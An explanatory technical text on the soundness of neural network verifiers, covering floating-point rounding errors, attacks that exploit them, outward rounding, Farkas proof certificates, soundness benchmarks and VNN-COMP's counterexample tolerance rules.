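Start-up time can favour a CPU tool on easy instances. A slow start doesn't lower a tool's score in the competition, but users still have to wait. At 2026 start-up times, restarting the tool for each of the 1,080 sentence-classification instances would add about 16 minutes of start-up time with nnenum and more than three hours with the GPU tool ACT. Loading the tool once for the whole batch would avoid most of that delay.

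## How far can a verifier's answer be trusted?

The proofs that a verifier is sound and complete assume exact real arithmetic, but both the verifier and the network compute in floating point. Rounding can make an answer wrong when a property holds or fails by a tiny margin. Verifiers also contain bugs. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, ran five leading verifiers on 225 instances built so that the property holds. Three of the five gave false sat answers (reports that a counterexample exists), eight in total.

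### How rounding reverses a verdict

The property y ≤ 1.99999999 of the small network is false, because y = 2 at (1, 0). In single precision, neighbouring numbers just below 2 are about 0.00000012 apart, so a program that reads the threshold in this format stores it as 2. It then checks y ≤ 2, which holds, and returns unsat. Double precision gives the right answer here, but the same error occurs for thresholds much closer to 2.

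An error of 0.00000001 in the output rarely matters in practice. Large weights can turn such errors into large ones, though. Suppose that further layers of the small network compute

v = (y + 10⁸) − 10⁸,  q = y − v.

In exact arithmetic, v equals y, so q is 0 for every input and the property q ≤ 1 holds. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart. Since y is at most 2, y + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸, which makes v = 0 and q = y. A verifier can therefore correctly prove q ≤ 1 for the network in exact arithmetic, even though the same network outputs q = 2 at (1, 0) when it runs in single precision.

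The order of operations also affects the result. A program that computes (10⁸ − 10⁸) + y gets v = y even in single precision. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that fast convolution algorithms produce different outputs depending on such choices, and that ONNX files don't fully specify them. Two programs can therefore run the same network file and give different answers about whether a property holds.

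### Attacks on complete verifiers

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed an efficient search for inputs on which a network's behavior contradicts the verifier's answer. They verified the networks with MIPVerify and ran them with several implementations in PyTorch. They also showed that an attacker who can change a network's weights or architecture can exploit rounding errors to make CROWN give wrong results.

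An attacker can also target the verifier's own calculation. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that a complete method guarantees exact results only if the network uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic and the verifier is reliable. They used round-off errors to build networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes, in an attack that exploited the MILP solver.

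The big-M encoding shows why large numbers are risky for such a solver. It contains the constraint a ≤ uδ, where a is a neuron's output, u is an upper bound on that output, and δ = 0 means the neuron is inactive. MILP solvers accept values of δ very close to 0 or 1 as integers. If u is 10⁸ and the solver treats δ = 0.00001 as 0, a supposedly inactive neuron can output up to 1,000.

Both attacks involve someone who looks for rounding errors, so they don't show how often a verifier is wrong about an ordinary trained network. They matter most when the user didn't train the network and has no reason to trust whoever did.

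### Verifying the program instead

A software verifier analyses program code and can follow floating-point rounding rules exactly, so in principle it could check the network that actually runs. Manino and colleagues give an example of behaviour that real-valued analysis would miss. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x, because adding 1 rounds the denominator up.

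Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers. The programs range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

Functions such as tanh are also a problem, because the C standard library leaves their exact behaviour to each implementation. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, but the results hardly improved. Most of the tools improved between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark, but for now checking the program itself is not a practical replacement for the verifiers in VNN-COMP.

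### Rounding outwards

A verifier can prevent rounding errors in its own calculation from causing a false proof by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds the upper bounds 1.26 and 0.0123. Rounding the exact sum, 1.2723, to the nearest number gives 1.27, which is too low to be a valid upper bound, while rounding up gives 1.28. This makes the bounds slightly looser, so the verifier may have to split more often.

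In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers state that their tool maintains floating-point soundness and that its output bounds always contain the true results. No other tool description in the report includes this claim.

Outward rounding doesn't solve the problem with q. A verifier that tracks how q depends on y would still prove that q is almost exactly 0, which is true of the exact network. To cover the running network as well, the verifier's bounds must allow for the rounding error of every operation in that network. Jia and Rinard call for this and mention quantised networks as an alternative. Addition and multiplication cause no rounding errors in a quantised network that uses only integers, as long as none of them is too large for its format.

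### Certificates for unsat answers

Instead of making the whole verifier trustworthy, its developers can have it write a proof that a much simpler program checks. For a case that an LP solver has found infeasible, the proof is a list of multipliers. Farkas's lemma states that linear inequalities Ax ≤ b have no solution exactly when there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 with

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

Multiplying each inequality by its λ and adding them up then gives 0 ≤ λᵀb, which is false.

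For the property y ≤ 2.5 in the case z₂ ≤ 0, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = a₁ and a counterexample would need a₁ ≥ 2.5. The certificate combines this condition with two input limits and the upper bound from the first neuron's triangle relaxation, a₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

| Inequality | Multiplier | Contribution to the left side | Contribution to the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| −a₁ ≤ −2.5 | 1 | −a₁ | −2.5 |
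| a₁ − x₁/2 − x₂/2 ≤ 1 | 1 | a₁ − x₁/2 − x₂/2 | 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 1 | ½ | x₁/2 | ½ |
| x₂ ≤ 1 | ½ | x₂/2 | ½ |
| Sum | | 0 | −½ |

The sum is 0 ≤ −½, which is false, so the case contains no counterexample. A checker can confirm this by multiplying and adding exact fractions. It must also confirm that z₁ lies between −2 and 2, because the triangle depends on those bounds. A proof of the whole property needs a certificate for each of the three final cases and a check that the cases together cover every input.

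The solver that finds the multipliers may round them. If it returns 0.4999999 instead of ½ for both input limits, the left side becomes −0.0000001(x₁ + x₂) instead of 0. Since x₁ and x₂ are at most 1, the left side is never below −0.0000002, which still contradicts a right side of about −0.5. A checker that accounts for the leftover term can therefore accept the certificate. If the property held by a much smaller margin, the multipliers would have to be more accurate.

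The proof grows with the search tree, because every split adds a final case. Reluplex made 1.5 million splits on property φ₁, so a proof of this form would need about 1.5 million certificates. Producing a certificate takes little extra work when the LP solver has already computed the multipliers, but the verifier has to store every certificate and the checker has to read them all.

Marabou can produce proofs of unsat, and Kaulen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by NeuralSAT's developers, *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Such proofs protect against solver rounding and most bugs in the verifier's search, since neither can make an invalid certificate valid. They don't protect against a checker that reads the network or the property incorrectly. Like outward rounding, they apply to the network in exact arithmetic, which can differ from the running network, so a proof of q ≤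 1 could be valid while the running network outputs 2.

A safeguard that takes less computation is to look for contradictions during the search. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the results lie within the bounds it computed. If a bug had produced the bound z₁ ≤ 1.5 in the small network, the input (1, 1) would reveal it, because z₁ = 2 there. This test can expose a wrong bound but can't prove that all bounds are right.

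### Tests with known answers

Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal a false unsat answer because the correct answers are usually unknown. The vision transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP is especially unlikely to reveal one, since its proposers removed most instances with counterexamples. They warn that it may not reflect soundness problems. In their CIFAR-100 benchmark, they deliberately kept some instances with counterexamples, which make up about 18% of the total.

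The SAT ReLU benchmark, proposed by Edoardo Manino, uses 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. It converts each formula into a network, much as in the NP-hardness proof, so the known answer for the formula is also the correct answer for the verifier. The benchmark can reveal both false "satisfiable" and false "unsatisfiable" answers.

SoundnessBench comes from the α-β-CROWN team and contains only sat instances. Its counterexamples are designed to be hard to find with standard attacks such as projected gradient descent. An unsat answer on this benchmark probably indicates a bug, even if no other tool finds the counterexample.

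Troxell and colleagues built the opposite kind of test, in which the property always holds. Several of their constructions resemble cases from the small network:

- In one, the margin by which the property holds is smallest at a corner of the input box, so checking the corners proves the property, just as it did for y ≤ 2.5.
- Another uses pairs of neurons that can't both be inactive, such as those with inputs x₁ + 0.1 and −x₁ + 0.1. Each is unstable on its own, and a relaxation that treats them separately allows both to output 0.
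- A third uses a MILP solver to compute the smallest radius at which a counterexample exists, then asks the verifier about a slightly smaller one. For y < 1.9 and inputs around (0, 0), that radius is 0.95, because y reaches at most 2ε. With 99.9% of it, the property holds by only about 0.002.

The table shows the results for all 225 instances, with a time limit of ten minutes each.

| Verifier | Correct (unsat) | False sat | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
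|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false answers, such as those at 99.9% of the exact radius, to numerical tolerances. But some of their own labels also depend on floating-point arithmetic. The labels for the 31 exact-radius instances rely on a MILP solver. For the 22 polynomial networks, they searched for violations from 50 random starting points and kept an instance if they found none, which is strong evidence but not proof that none exist.

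A separate test with a radius slightly above the exact one revealed a more serious error in one widely used verifier, which the paper doesn't name. A robustness query for ten classes has nine alternatives, one for each wrong class, and the answer should be sat if any of them is feasible. The verifier's MILP step instead returned the result for the last alternative it checked. If the image could be misclassified as class 3 but not as the last class on the list, the verifier could return unsat. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

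The study ran all five tools on a server with 32 CPU cores, so it also compares recent verifiers on equal CPU hardware. On 90 instances with fully connected MNIST networks, PyRAT solved 47, α-β-CROWN 41, Marabou 38, nnenum 37 and NeuralSAT 35. On 30 instances with convolutional networks, Marabou led with 20, ahead of NeuralSAT with 18 and α-β-CROWN with 15. α-β-CROWN had a clear lead in the competition but did not come first on either of these small samples.

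### When is a counterexample valid?

Even sat answers can be hard to check. In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore calculated the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶.

| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, 10⁻⁶ | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, 10⁻⁶ |
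|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

The tolerance put nnenum ahead of NNV, although neither tool's answers had changed. NNV lost 99 points, about a perfect score on one benchmark, because of 19 answers. The number of correct sat answers stayed the same for every tool, while the number of correct unsat answers fell by exactly the number of answers newly counted as incorrect.

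The small network shows how a tolerance can penalise a correct proof. The property y ≤ 2.0000005 holds because y is at most 2. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, any input that gives y above 1.9999995 counts as a counterexample. The input (1, 0) does, so a tool that proved the property loses 150 points. Some of the newly incorrect answers may have been correct proofs like this. However, SobolBox gave 382 of the 433, and it only samples inputs, so many of its answers may really have been wrong.

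The 2026 rule decides separately whether a counterexample earns a reward and whether it refutes other tools' answers. The input must lie within the allowed set, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and accept outputs that fall short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁴. For the counterexample (1, 0), where y = 2, the rule works as follows:

| Property | Verdict on the counterexample | Points | Makes unsat answers incorrect? |
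|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 1.9 | correct | 10 | yes |
| y ≤ 2.00005 | correct with tolerance | 10 | no |
| y ≤ 2.1 | incorrect | −150 | no |

A near miss can no longer cause another tool's correct proof to be scored as an error. But in the second row, sat and unsat answers both get full points, although only unsat is correct. A tool can thus earn points for a false counterexample if the property holds by no more than 10⁻⁴.

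The reference run also rounds, so its result can differ from that of the exact arithmetic many verifiers assume. Fixing the software version makes the results reproducible, but the organisers acknowledge that verdicts on borderline cases still depend on the implementation. The check runs on the CPU of the machine type each team chose, so the same borderline input could in principle count as a full counterexample for one tool and a near miss for another.
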